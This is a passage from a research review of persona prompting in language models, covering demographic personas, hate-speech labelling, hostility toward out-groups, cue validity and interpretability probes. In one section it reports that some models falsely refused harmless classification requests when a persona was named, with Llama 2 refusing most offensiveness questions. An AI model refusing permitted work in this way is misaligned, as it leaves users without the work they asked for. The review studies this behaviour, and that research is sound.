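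A small distance may therefore reflect how people write rather than the model's default persona. Able-bodied people are an unmarked group, like white people in Cheng and colleagues' study, so their label has fewer distinctive words associated with it than "Buddhist" does. Descriptions with no social meaning, such as "left-handed", would show how much any added detail changes a reply. If "able-bodied" changed the reply no more than "left-handed" did, the small distance would not be evidence that the model's default persona is able-bodied.

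Some of the changes look like learned stereotypes. When Gemma 2 played an old person speaking to a young one, it added "honey", "kid" and "my dear". Novels and films also portray old people this way, so we can't tell from this example whether the model was applying a stereotype or imitating fiction.

Differences between identities also grew when one character had power over the other. For GPT-4o mini, the average standard deviation of the win rates rose from 0.052 to 0.080, and it also rose for the other four models. But the equal and unequal scenarios used different stories, so power may not be the cause. A cleaner test would use the same story and change only whether Blake is Alex's supervisor or colleague.

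### Hate speech and the reasons for a label

People disagree about what counts as hate speech, so a persona could reasonably change a model's judgment. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and list the words that led to each label. They compared 21 personas, such as "Muslim", "right-wing" and "not lonely", with a prompt that had no persona, and ran each condition three times.

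The effect depended on the model. Of the 21 personas, 11 brought Mistral-Medium's labels significantly closer to those of human annotators, while 16 made Qwen3-32B's labels significantly worse. GPT-OSS-120B changed the least. On a scale where the three labels are one step apart, Mistral-Medium's labels differed from the annotators' by an average of 0.72 steps without a persona and 0.55 with the atheist persona.

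The atheist persona may have improved Mistral-Medium's score by making the model more lenient, without improving its understanding of hate speech. All three models labeled posts too harshly with every persona, and 301 of the 500 posts were normal, so a persona that only made a model more lenient would improve its score. The best personas did flag fewer harmless posts. Nearly the same personas also did best whether a post targeted a gender, a race or a religion, which would be surprising if each persona brought its own group's perspective.

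The words the models cited as reasons for their labels fit this explanation. Although the labels improved in some cases, no persona significantly increased the overlap between the cited words and those human annotators had highlighted, and several reduced it. Yang and colleagues caution that the cited words may not reflect what happens inside the model. A researcher could separate leniency from understanding by asking for a severity score from 0 to 100 for each post. A more lenient persona would lower all the scores, while one with better judgment would rank the posts more accurately.

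Political personas disagreed with each other the most. Agreement between Mistral-Medium's political personas was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.83 within every other category. One post was a joke that white South Africans "look corporate in their swimming costumes". GPT-OSS labeled it normal when answering as a right-wing person, offensive as a left-wing person and hate speech as a person with higher education. As someone with no formal education, it labeled the post offensive and began its response with "I ain't never been to school much". The dialect is clearly a learned caricature, but it may not have determined the label.

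Yang and colleagues also compared personas that combined age, gender and ethnicity with human annotators from six demographic groups, on movie reviews and commonsense questions. Matching the persona to the annotators' group brought no significant benefit. The labels were nearly identical across personas, with agreement between 0.84 and 0.98.

### Refusing to answer for some groups

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how personas affect false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, in 16 open models trained to follow instructions. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is, with 15 personas and nine wordings for each of the three tasks. The prompts asked how a member of the group would classify the text, so the models were answering about a persona rather than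 as one.

On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness questions and 14.7% of the offensiveness questions. Black personas had the highest average refusal rate, at 14.7%, followed by white personas at 12.3%. The rates for male and able-bodied personas were just over 4%. A tendency to refuse when race comes up would explain the high rates for both Black and white personas better than a negative stereotype of Black people would. However, Asian personas were not among the five with the most refusals.

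The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 87% of the offensiveness questions with a persona, but it also refused about 75% without one. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused 0.1% with a persona. Newer Qwen models also refused less, while newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refusing 13%. A newer model may refuse less just because its developers trained it to, without any change in how it represents the groups.

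The count may also overstate refusals for persona prompts. The researchers' program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with certain phrases, including "I cannot" and "No,". But "No" may be a valid answer to a question that begins "Would a Black person classify...". The prompts without a persona asked the model to classify the text directly, so they would rarely lead to that reply. Some of the difference in refusals may therefore come from the grammar of the question. This could matter most for prompts that let the model write more than a label, which produced nearly all the counted refusals for Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B.

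Researchers could read a sample of the replies to see how serious this is. They could then ask how "a left-handed person" would classify the text, to test whether a model avoids speaking for other people in general or only for groups it treats as sensitive.

### Hostility toward "them"

Instead of asking models to judge a text, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, had them complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The models did this without a persona, as an American liberal and as an American conservative. GPT-4.1 then scored the "They are" sentences for hostility from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for four of the main models and for OLMoE, a small open model that the researchers tested separately:

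| Model | No persona | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |
| OLMoE | 12.7 | 20.1 | 22.1 |

Both personas raised hostility in every model in the table, and the conservative one raised it more. GPT-4.1's scores for individual sentences differed from human scores by 12.6 points on average. Random errors would largely cancel out over many sentences, but the comparison would be biased if GPT-4.1 consistently overrated the hostility of conservative language. The 3.3-point gap between personas for Llama 3.1 is too small to mean much without a check for this bias.

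The increase over no persona is hard to interpret because the topic changed too. Prama and colleagues set the persona prompts in the context of American politics, which people often write about angrily. The words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "dancing" without a persona, and "hypocritical" and "intolerant" with a political one. A prompt that asked for sentences about politics without assigning a side would separate the effect of the topic from that of the identity.

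The gap between liberal and conservative personas could be a stereotype or a fair imitation of what each side writes. To find out, researchers would need to have real liberals and conservatives complete the same sentences. Testing personas from two invented parties would show how much hostility the model adds to any political rivalry. When the prompt named the opposing party as the target, hostility rose further, by an average of 9.1% for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones.

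Prama and colleagues attribute OLMoE's low scores to training data without social media. That is possible, but OLMoE is also much smaller than most of the other models and had different post-training. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with social media data and one without. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) makes bias easier to recognize by having a model with a persona choose between a peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. Sometimes the similar peer is wrong, so siding with it is an error and not just a difference in tone.

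Prama and colleagues also trained three older models to prefer neutral judgments to biased ones. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was tested without a persona, its hostility score fell from 75.4 before training to 18.4 after. These scores describe only the model's output, and the training targeted this one bias, unlike ordinary safety tuning. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) found that the internal pathways behind "us" and "them" in GPT-2 and Llama models reorganize under fine-tuning, which a hostility score could not measure.

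## Do results depend on how the group is named?

Most of the studies described so far name the group directly in the prompt, with a label such as "an Asian woman" or "a religious person". A researcher could instead write "Ms. Huang", or have the persona mention her race during an interview. If the model's replies change a lot with that choice, the results of a study that uses only one version reflect the wording as well as the group.

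This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what researchers intend it to measure. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check that uses several methods to measure several traits. Two measures of the same trait should agree more closely than two measures that share only a method. For persona prompts, the replies to "Ms. Huang" should resemble the replies to "an Asian woman" more than they resemble the replies to "Ms. Olson".

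### Nine ways to assign a persona

Lutz and colleagues first read the prompts in 47 papers that simulate personas. Of these, 30 assigned the role directly, 14 described the persona in the third person, and only four used an interview. To signal the group, 26 papers used an ordinary description, 12 used categories as on a form ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), and four used names. Much of what researchers know about personas therefore comes from direct instructions with explicit labels.

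Lutz and colleagues combined the three ways of assigning a role with the three ways of signaling a group to make nine types of prompt, and wrote each in two phrasings. The names paired "Mr.", "Ms." or "Mx." with one of ten surnames per racial group. Five post-trained models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups defined by race and gender. The models also answered 100 Pew Research Center poll questions as members of eight of those groups. The study included no base models and didn't measure activations.

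The researchers counted distinguishing words with the log-odds method from *Marked Personas*, then used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the count:

| Model | Name instead of description | Interview instead of direct instruction | Second phrasing instead of first | Hispanic persona instead of white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +1.8 | +14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | +1.1 | +6.3 |
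| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.4 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | +1.0 | +6.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

In four of the five models, replacing the description with a name changed the count more than replacing a white persona with a Hispanic one. Minor rewording, such as "Act as" instead of "You are", made little difference, and its effect was statistically significant only for OLMo 2 7B. Describing the persona in the third person had no consistent effect.

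Names and interviews also reduced some stereotypes in all five models, including "resilience" for Black personas and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones. How the group was named could also change the language of the reply. When English prompts told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, it wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. When the same format used a surname such as Garcia instead, it wrote all of them in English.

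The poll questions gave a different result. Lutz and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of real respondents. To calculate it, one finds the way of turning one distribution of answers into the other that requires the least movement, counted as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves along the answer scale. The interview format reduced the distance in four models, by 0.006 to 0.019, while names reduced it in one model and increased it in another. All five models came closer to Black respondents than to white ones, by 0.030 to 0.041, so here the group mattered more than the format. But a model that ignored the persona could produce the same gap if the answers it gave for everyone happened to be closer to those of Black respondents.

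### Less stereotyping or a weaker signal?

Lutz and colleagues recommend interviews and suggest using names carefully, but a name could reduce stereotypes just because the model doesn't connect it with the intended group. Their surnames for Black Americans included Diallo, Pierrelouis and Jeanbaptiste, and in one model's self-description, Mr. Jeanbaptiste was portrayed as a history enthusiast from Paris rather than as a Black American.

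This explanation works less well for the interviews, which can state the group openly. But Gemma 3 often dropped its role in the interview format, and for some groups it did so in every reply. Removing those replies means fewer words can pass a significance test, so Gemma's large decrease may partly reflect missing data. The result is more convincing for Llama 3.3 and the two OLMo models, which dropped the role in at most 2.4% of replies.

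### Four cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four demographic cues using 14.8 million prompts. The cues describe a user who wants advice, not a role for the model to play, so the results apply to persona prompts only indirectly. The researchers chose questions about medical care, salaries and legal rights whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender.

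The explicit cue was a note such as "User is a Black male". The implicit cues were a first name, an earlier conversation that a member of the group had with a chatbot, and, for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. In the translation, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue, then correlated these shifts. The shifts from different cues for the same racial group had an average correlation of 0.66, while those from the same cue for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98. The type of cue mattered more than the group, which is the opposite of what Campbell and Fiske's standard requires.

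Three separate lists of first names gave nearly identical results, with a correlation of 0.99, although they had few names in common. This is weak evidence of stability, because results for Black and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99. The models may have been reacting mainly to being given any name at all.

The estimated gap between Black and white users also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to get the more favorable answers with one cue and white users with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. A single cue led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

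Many of these gaps were small, though. Depending on the cue, the salaries Llama 3.1 recommended for Black users ranged from 0.6% lower to 1.5% higher than those for white users. The largest gaps for any model and task were about 8%. "No difference" also counted as a conclusion, so some disagreements were between a small gap and no gap.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* describes a similar pattern in seven models. Average answers under six cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Yet answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute when users stated their identity in their own message, and in only one when a name appeared in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Both findings can be true because most of the correlation comes from differences between questions. For example, a surgeon's salary is higher than a cashier's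 whatever the cue. The correlation can therefore stay high even when the much smaller gaps between groups change a lot.

### What else does a cue signal?

Cues can disagree because models often don't recognize the group. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. This is how often they answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
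|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

A low rate makes a weak effect of names hard to interpret. The model may have failed to link the name to a race, or post-training may have made it less likely to guess anyone's race.

Names also carry information about age, class and religion. The study's list of Black women's names included both Hattie and Taniyah, which sound two or three generations apart, and its list of white men's names included Shlomo and Stavros. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models choose between pairs of names to fill a blank in a sentence. Gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. A study that doesn't match its names on age and popularity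 could therefore mistake their effects for an effect of race. Class is harder to control for. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked how its names were perceived and found that perceived social status tracked perceived race.

Dialect has the same problem, because many Black Americans don't speak African American Vernacular English and its use varies with region and formality. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower for questions written in it. It may have reacted to the grammar, or to what the grammar suggests about class, without using a racial category, so the result is poor evidence about how the model represents Black people. It is still good evidence of unequal treatment, because a Black user who writes this way would get the lower figure.

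Earlier conversations differ in topic as well as author. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic predicted a model's advice much better than the user's group did. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two most distant groups averaged $342, while individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000. The best linear probes trained on the activations of two post-trained models scored only about 70 out of 100 in balanced tests with two groups, where guessing would score about 50.

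Researchers can signal nationality through the language of the prompt. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared persona prompts with prompts in 12 foreign languages. With personas, the models' advice sounded warmer but was less concrete and less tailored to the particular relationship.

Researchers can test whether people understand a cue before giving it to a model. For *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), annotators read sentences containing indirect cues and named the group that came to mind. Only 60 of the 140 cues passed this test.

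### What can a single cue establish?

If a study refers to Black women only as "a Black woman", its data can support the claim that this label makes the model more likely to write "resilience". Claiming that the model represents Black women as resilient also requires measurements of the model's internals and evidence that the association persists when the group is named differently.

An implicit cue doesn't necessarily reveal what the model represents more accurately than an explicit one. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026), explicit gender cues led to female-associated responses 93.1% of the time for one type of ADHD, compared with 60.7% for implicit cues. The clinical benchmark was 61.3%. The paper suggests that the explicit cue may have triggered training against bias, which overcorrected. If so, the gap between the two cues would partly reflect the effects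 of post-training. Testing this would require giving both cues to the base model too.

### Separating the group from the cue

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the things that might matter. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model describes Asian women as "quiet" more often than white women. They signal the group with either a label or a surname (Ms. Huang or Ms. Olson), and begin the prompt with either "You are" or "Act as". They collect 100 replies to each of the eight prompts. These invented numbers show how often "quiet" appears:

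| Prompt | Asian woman | White woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are", label | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| "Act as", label | 44% | 14% | 30 points |
| "You are", surname | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| "Act as", surname | 22% | 12% | 10 points |

The averages separate the effects:

group effect = (30 + 30 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 20 points

cue effect = 27 (average with labels) − 15 (average with surnames) = 12 points

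phrasing effect = 23 (average with "Act as") − 19 (average with "You are") = 4 points

group-by-cue interaction = 30 (gap with labels) − 10 (gap with surnames) = 20 points.

Labels bring out "quiet" more often than surnames do for both groups (the cue effect), and they also widen the gap between the groups (the interaction). The phrasing raises every number by four points, so it doesn't affect the gap. A study with only labels would find a gap of 30 points, and one with only surnames would find a gap of 10 points in the same direction.

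The interaction could arise simply because the model does not always infer ethnicity from a surname. If it identified Ms. Huang as Asian in only a third of its replies, and otherwise wrote about her as it would about Ms. Olson, a 30-point gap would shrink to 10. The researchers should check how often the model identifies the surname as Asian before they conclude that it associates the stereotype with the label rather than the group.

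Now suppose the gap with surnames were −10 points, so that Ms. Olson was the quieter one. The average group effect would still be +10, but it would describe neither cue correctly. Researchers should therefore report the gap for each cue as well as the average.

With 100 replies per prompt, the standard error is about 2.7 points for the group effect and 5.5 for the interaction. These errors cover only the randomness of the replies. The researchers need more names and phrasings to find out whether "Ms. Chen" would give the same result as "Ms. Huang", or whether a third phrasing would match the first two.

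Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how badly things can go when a study neglects this. They took 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers, split them into two halves and asked simulated shoppers whether they would be interested. Both halves describe the same product, so a standard test should find a difference about 5% of the time. In some settings it did so more than 80% of the time. In their model, the probability pᵢⱼ that persona i says yes to paraphrase j follows

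logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], pᵢ is the persona's usual probability of saying yes, uⱼ is a shift that paraphrase j causes in all personas, and εᵢⱼ is a shift specific to one persona and paraphrase. Adding personas doesn't average out uⱼ, because all of them share it. Helm and Priebe therefore average over the personas first and treat each paraphrase as one observation. For a fixed number of prompts, more paraphrases usually helped more than more repetitions. In a comparison of groups, giving every group the same paraphrases removes much of the shared shift, as in the example above.

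### When does a finding count as stable?

Persona studies can still be useful even if their results are sensitive to cues. An explicit label is the right test when the research question is about labels, since users do write prompts such as "Describe a Black woman". Small changes in wording may also matter less than critics fear. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas (2026)* found that rewording the instruction to answer in character had only a modest effect, and Lutz and colleagues found much the same for their alternative phrasings.

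A finding that holds across different kinds of cue deserves more weight than one from a single cue. A surname may suggest a social class, and a label may make the model write more about identity. If both produce the word "resilience" for Black women, neither side effect easily explains the result. The effect can vary in size, because some cues are weaker than others, but its direction should be the same for nearly all cues that the model recognizes, across several phrasings and many names of similar age and popularity. The gap between groups should also be larger than the gap between two sets of white names or two runs of the same prompt.

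The range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so the range of scores across six groups will on average exceed the difference between two repeated runs even when the groups don't differ at all. Morla and colleagues compared these two quantities and at first took a ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias, although it is close to the ratio expected by chance.

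In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models the same patient cases, with race and sex either stated or signaled by one of two names per group, and measured how much answers varied between repeated runs. In the larger of their two studies, which tested 24 configurations of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Any differences in rated pain were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, whether race and sex were stated or signaled by name. The results for opioids were less certain, since the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

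Even when a model's output stays the same however a group is named, it may not come from a single internal representation. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three post-trained models as they read hospital notes. Some notes stated the patient's race, and others only hinted at it through a language or country. The probes for stated race pointed toward words such as "Asian" and "African", while the probes for hints pointed toward "Korea" and "Haiti". For white patients, the probes for hints pointed toward Russia, because Russian was the language those notes mentioned most often for them. The neurons found with the two kinds of probe partly overlapped, so a probe trained only on labels could miss some of what a model computes when it reads a surname.

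## Where is group identity encoded, and is it used?

Researchers can use a probe to look for a persona's identity in a model's activations, or they can alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. These methods often identify different parts of the network.

Five recent studies have looked inside models in one or both of these ways. Only two used persona prompts. None compared a base model's activations with those of its safety-tuned version, so the studies can't show what safety tuning changes. They do provide evidence that a model's representation of a group doesn't necessarily affect its answer.

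### Following one word through the network

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave three small assistant models about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered under personas such as "an Asian student", "a White student" and "a good student", using 16 adjectives in all. Each adjective is a single token, so two persona prompts differ in only one place.

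The persona rarely changed whether an answer was right. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, got 188 questions right only as a White student and 157 right only as a Black student, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Negative adjectives such as "stupid" lowered the probability of the right answer by only about a quarter of a percentage point compared with positive ones.

To trace these small effects, Poonia and Jain took questions that the model got right as one student and wrong as another. They copied the activations of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured

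effect = change in the right answer's logit − average change in the logits of all four options.

A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If patching raises the right answer's logit by 0.5 and the average logit by 0.2, the effect is 0.3. A component that raises all four scores equally has no effect by this measure, because it doesn't favor any answer.

In the 16-layer Llama model, feed-forward layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11 had the largest effects. The early layers mattered mainly at the adjective. In layer 1, copying the activations there had nearly as much effect as copying them at every position. Only feed-forward layers near the end of the network affected the answer directly. So the early layers seem to compute something about the persona at the word "Asian", and attention in the middle layers carries it to later positions.

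Each attention layer has many heads, which can draw on different positions. Of the 12 influential heads that Poonia and Jain examined, five consistently gave extra weight to racial words. When the researchers replaced the early activations for "Asian" with those for "good", these heads paid less attention to the word's position. This supports the proposed route, although this evidence comes from only one model and a small sample of questions.

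The words "good" and "bad" take much the same route, so the route isn't special to social groups. Poonia and Jain also suggest that these components introduce bias, because patching in activations from a neutral "helpful assistant" improved the Asian student's answers. But they had selected 262 questions that the assistant got right and the Asian student got wrong. The Asian student got another 227 questions right that the assistant got wrong, and the same patch would presumably have made those answers worse.

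### Where personas differ most

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers where the representations of personas differ most, but didn't test what effect these differences have. They used statements that another language model had written for 14 kinds of people, including conservatives, utilitarians and extraverts. Each kind had 300 statements that fit the person and 300 that didn't. For example, "I am quiet and don't socialize much" didn't fit the extravert.

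The researchers ran the statements through three assistant models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token in each of 32 layers. They reduced the activations to the few directions of greatest variation and compared the fitting statements with the others. The gap between the two sets was largest in the final third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between their centers grew from 0.4 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last.

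That overstates the change, because activations tend to grow as each layer adds to them. The silhouette score compares the gap between the sets with the spread inside them, so it doesn't depend on scale. It rose only from 0.50 to 0.79, where 1 is the maximum, so the two sets were already fairly distinct early on.

Cintas and colleagues also searched the activations in Llama 3's last layer for numbers that took unusual values when a statement fit a persona. Of the 4,096 numbers, 17.6% did so for all five ethical outlooks, but only 9.4% for all four political personas. More were unique to each political persona (2.1–5.5%) than to each ethical one (0.4–1.4%). Political views were therefore easier to tell apart in this model than moral philosophies.

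Late layers stand out here, whereas early and middle layers mattered most in Poonia and Jain's study. Both results can be right, because a difference that starts at one word can keep growing as later layers build on it, so it needn't be largest where it first affects the answer. The inputs also differ, since these models read finished statements without being told to play a role. A model that reads "I support marriage equality" has to represent what the sentence means, whether or not it associates the view with liberals. Cintas and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and suggest editing the activations as a next step.

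### A phone book and a map

Robbani calls a group representation readable if a probe can recover the group's opinions from it, faithful if it arranges groups according to how their real opinions differ, and used if the model's answers depend on it.

An earlier paper, *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, found that probes of models' internal activations matched people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did across 22 demographic groups. Robbani argues that such a probe can be right about every group without showing which groups have similar opinions. In a faithful representation, groups with similar opinions lie close together.

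To test the map, Robbani used the base model Mistral 7B and real answers from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The 169 groups each combined two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. They fell into six types, such as race with religion. For groups i and j, the human distance is

D_human(i, j) = average over questions of W(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the distribution of group i's answers to a question and W is the Wasserstein distance, which Lutz and colleagues also used. The model distance is

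D_model(i, j) = 1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where aᵢ stands for the activations at the end of a prompt that states group i's identity. Robbani's fidelity score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances within one type of group. It depends only on whether they put the pairs of groups in the same order.

Suppose the human distance is 0.10 between young and old Democrats, 0.30 between old Democrats and old Republicans, and 0.40 between young Democrats and old Republicans. If the model's distances for the same pairs are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, the model ranks the closest pair correctly but swaps the other two, so the rank correlation is 0.5. The correlation depends only on this order, so the model's much smaller distances don't affect it.

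Robbani's prompts state an identity without asking a poll question. Each comes in four versions: a statement about a survey respondent, a first-person statement, a profile in list form, and a question about the respondent's identity with its answer. A map built from only one template might reflect the wording as much as the group, and Tonneau and colleagues had shown that different cues for a group aren't interchangeable. Averaging the activations over four templates reduces the effect of wording, and comparing them shows which results depend on the template. For race with religion, the best location scored 0.16 with one template and 0.45 with another. But all four templates name the group with an explicit label, so they can't show whether surnames or dialect would produce the same map.

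Robbani scored 1,089 locations in the network, of which 1,024 were attention heads. With so many to choose from, the best will score well partly by luck, and even with the group labels shuffled, the best head could reach about 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore chose the best head using some of the templates or groups and scored it on the rest. The scores were still around 0.6 for age with party and for education with income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race with religion. One head in layer 11 had a significant score for all six types.

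Part of the match comes from the labels, because neighboring income brackets have similar names and people in them tend to have similar opinions. A small language model given only the labels scored 0.64 for education with income. When Robbani controlled for label similarity, the layer-11 head's score for those groups fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For the three types of group that include party, it stayed at 0.58 or 0.59. But Americans' opinions differ so much by party that a head could score fairly well just by separating Democrats from Republicans.

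The same pattern appeared in Qwen3 8B Base and in two versions that other researchers had trained further to imitate human behavior. Race with religion was again the weakest type. The extra training changed the scores by at most 0.09, in no consistent direction. Although the checkpoints are matched, the comparison provides little evidence about safety tuning because the extra training aimed at realistic simulation.

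### Does the model use the map?

The simplest test is to replace the whole identity in the prompt. If the model relies on an accurate representation of social groups, naming a different group should move its answers toward that group's opinions. On average, replacing the identity brought Mistral's predictions only 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, while the typical error was about 0.37. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 differed from people aged 50 to 64 by 11 points, but the model's prediction moved by 1.7 points.

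An assistant version of Mistral was almost as unresponsive as the base model. Swapping the identity moved its answers by 3.9% of its error, compared with 3.2% for the base model on the same questions. The assistant's error was much larger (0.66 against 0.37), although its answers moved in the right direction more often. The two models come from different releases, and Robbani compared only their outputs, so we can't tell from this comparison whether post-training changed the map.

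Robbani then used activation patching. At the token that states the identity, the patch copied the activations of all 32 heads in a layer from one group's run (the donor) into another's. The measure was

shift = W(prediction before patching, donor group's real answers) − W(prediction after patching, donor group's real answers).

A positive shift means that the patch moved the prediction toward the donor group's real opinions. For each type, Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups on the 20 questions where they disagreed most. The table compares the results for layer 11 with the quality of the map:

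| Groups defined by | Fidelity of the map | Movement when the prompt's identity changes (share of error) | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 0.234 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 0.150 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 0.114 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 0.267 |

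Robbani ran 12 such tests, six at layer 11 and six at layer 1, so a p-value has to be below about 0.004 to be convincing. Only race with ideology meets that threshold, although it has one of the poorer maps. Patching there produced 42% of the shift that a full change of identity produces. Education with income has one of the best maps, but patching had no detectable effect, so a faithful map evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

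The layer-11 head that did well for all six types was no better as a target for intervention. Copying its activations alone never moved the predictions significantly toward the donor group's opinions, and for race with religion it moved them away. When Robbani scrambled the copied activations, the predictions changed twice as much but in no consistent direction, so simple damage to the network doesn't explain these results.

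These tests could miss some uses of group identity. Twelve pairs per type is a small sample, and patching one layer may have little effect if other layers carry the same information. The measure also counts only movement toward a group's real opinions. If a model applied a false stereotype of Black Protestants, the shift could be zero or negative even though the identity had affected the answer.

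The map may also weaken before the model answers. When a poll question followed the identity, the layer-11 head's score for education with income fell from 0.67 to 0.10, and scores fell for every other type except race with religion. Robbani points out that scores measured with the question present don't predict the effect of patching either, but six types are too few for this comparison to show much.

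Another limit is that Robbani infers the model's opinion from the probabilities of the answer letters. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that such probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. When a model instead states what percentage of a group would choose each option, its figures better match the shape of the distribution of human opinion. Identity might therefore affect stated percentages or free text more than it affects answer-letter probabilities.

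Robbani's own probes mostly learned how Americans in general answer each question, which is easy to mistake for information about how groups differ. For age with party, Mistral's answers had an average error of 0.300, and a probe reduced it to 0.211. Guessing the average real answer of the other groups to the same question reduced it further, to 0.133. The probes also barely recovered how groups ranked on a given question. Their correlation with the true order was at most 0.07, while a perfect method could have reached about 0.8. An improvement over the model's own answers, like the one Jahanparast and colleagues found, therefore doesn't by itself show that a model encodes how groups differ.

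### Where a stereotype is readable and where it matters

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) studied stereotypes instead of group identity and used no personas. In one of its stories, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the text says the grandson was struggling with the app. The model is asked who wasn't comfortable using the phone. A model that relies on the stereotype will pick the grandfather.

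The researchers added either the right answer or the stereotyped one to each story, in four languages, and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two versions apart. The probe worked best at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and at layers 21 to 23 in the deeper Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Its peak scores were between 0.85 and 0.90, where guessing gives about 0.5. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.494 to 0.498, so the high scores weren't just due to the probes being flexible enough to fit any labels.

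But the shuffled labels can't show whether the probes detected stereotyped answers or wrong answers in general, because the stereotyped answer was wrong in every pair. Adding stories in which the grandfather is struggling would help separate the two, since the stereotyped answer would then be correct.

To estimate where activations influence the answer, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. In one comparison, the clean run included the sentence about who was struggling and the corrupted run left it out. For layer ℓ,

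attribution(ℓ) ≈ ∇m · (a_clean − a_corrupted).

Here m is the margin by which the right option's logit exceeds its strongest rival's in the corrupted run. The gradient ∇m lists how fast m would change if each number in that layer's activations rose slightly. Multiplying each rate by the clean activation minus the corrupted one, then adding the products, estimates how much m would change if the clean activations were copied in. For example, if the layer had only two activations, with rates of 0.5 and −0.2 and differences of 0.6 and 0.5, m would rise by about 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

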